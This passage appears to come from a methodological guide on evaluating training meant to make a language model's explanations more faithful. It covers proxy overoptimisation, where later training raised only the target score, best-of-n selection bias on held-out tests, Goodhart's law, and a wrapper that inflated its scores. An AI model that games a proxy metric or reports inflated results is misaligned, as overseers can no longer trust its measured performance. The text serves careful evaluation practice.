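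Despite the 8-point headline gain, the team can claim only that the model's explanations became slightly more informative about the kinds of change it was trained on. The result doesn't show that training beats a good prompt, or that the model has learned to report its reasons in general.

On the optimisation curve, the target score was 0.6, 1.4 and 2.0 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, while the contribution was 5.5, 7.2 and 7.1 points. The second half of training raised only the target score, so the team might prefer the model from the halfway point. If the team uses these 2,000 reviews to make that choice, it needs new reviews to measure how good that model is.

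### When a held-out test stops being held out

Using a test to choose the best model inflates that model's score on the test. Suppose a team saves 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%. On 2,000 reviews, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 81.7% on average, a gain of 1.7 points that comes entirely from luck. The inflation would be smaller in practice because the versions share the same reviews and much of the same training.

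Selecting a version this way is best-of-n applied to models instead of explanations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root of KL in their formula to earlier work on the bias from analysts choosing what to report after seeing the data.

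A whole field can overfit to a test in the same way. If each group keeps the training methods that do well on a popular set of cues, later methods will suit those cues even though no group trained on them. A team can prevent this by writing new cues after training has finished, or by keeping a final set of questions that it uses only once.

Testing on new data doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. For example, the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built inflated its scores on texts that weren't in its training data. The procedure can rule out particular rival explanations of a gain, but every held-out test is a proxy, and the procedure would not detect a weakness that all the chosen tests share.
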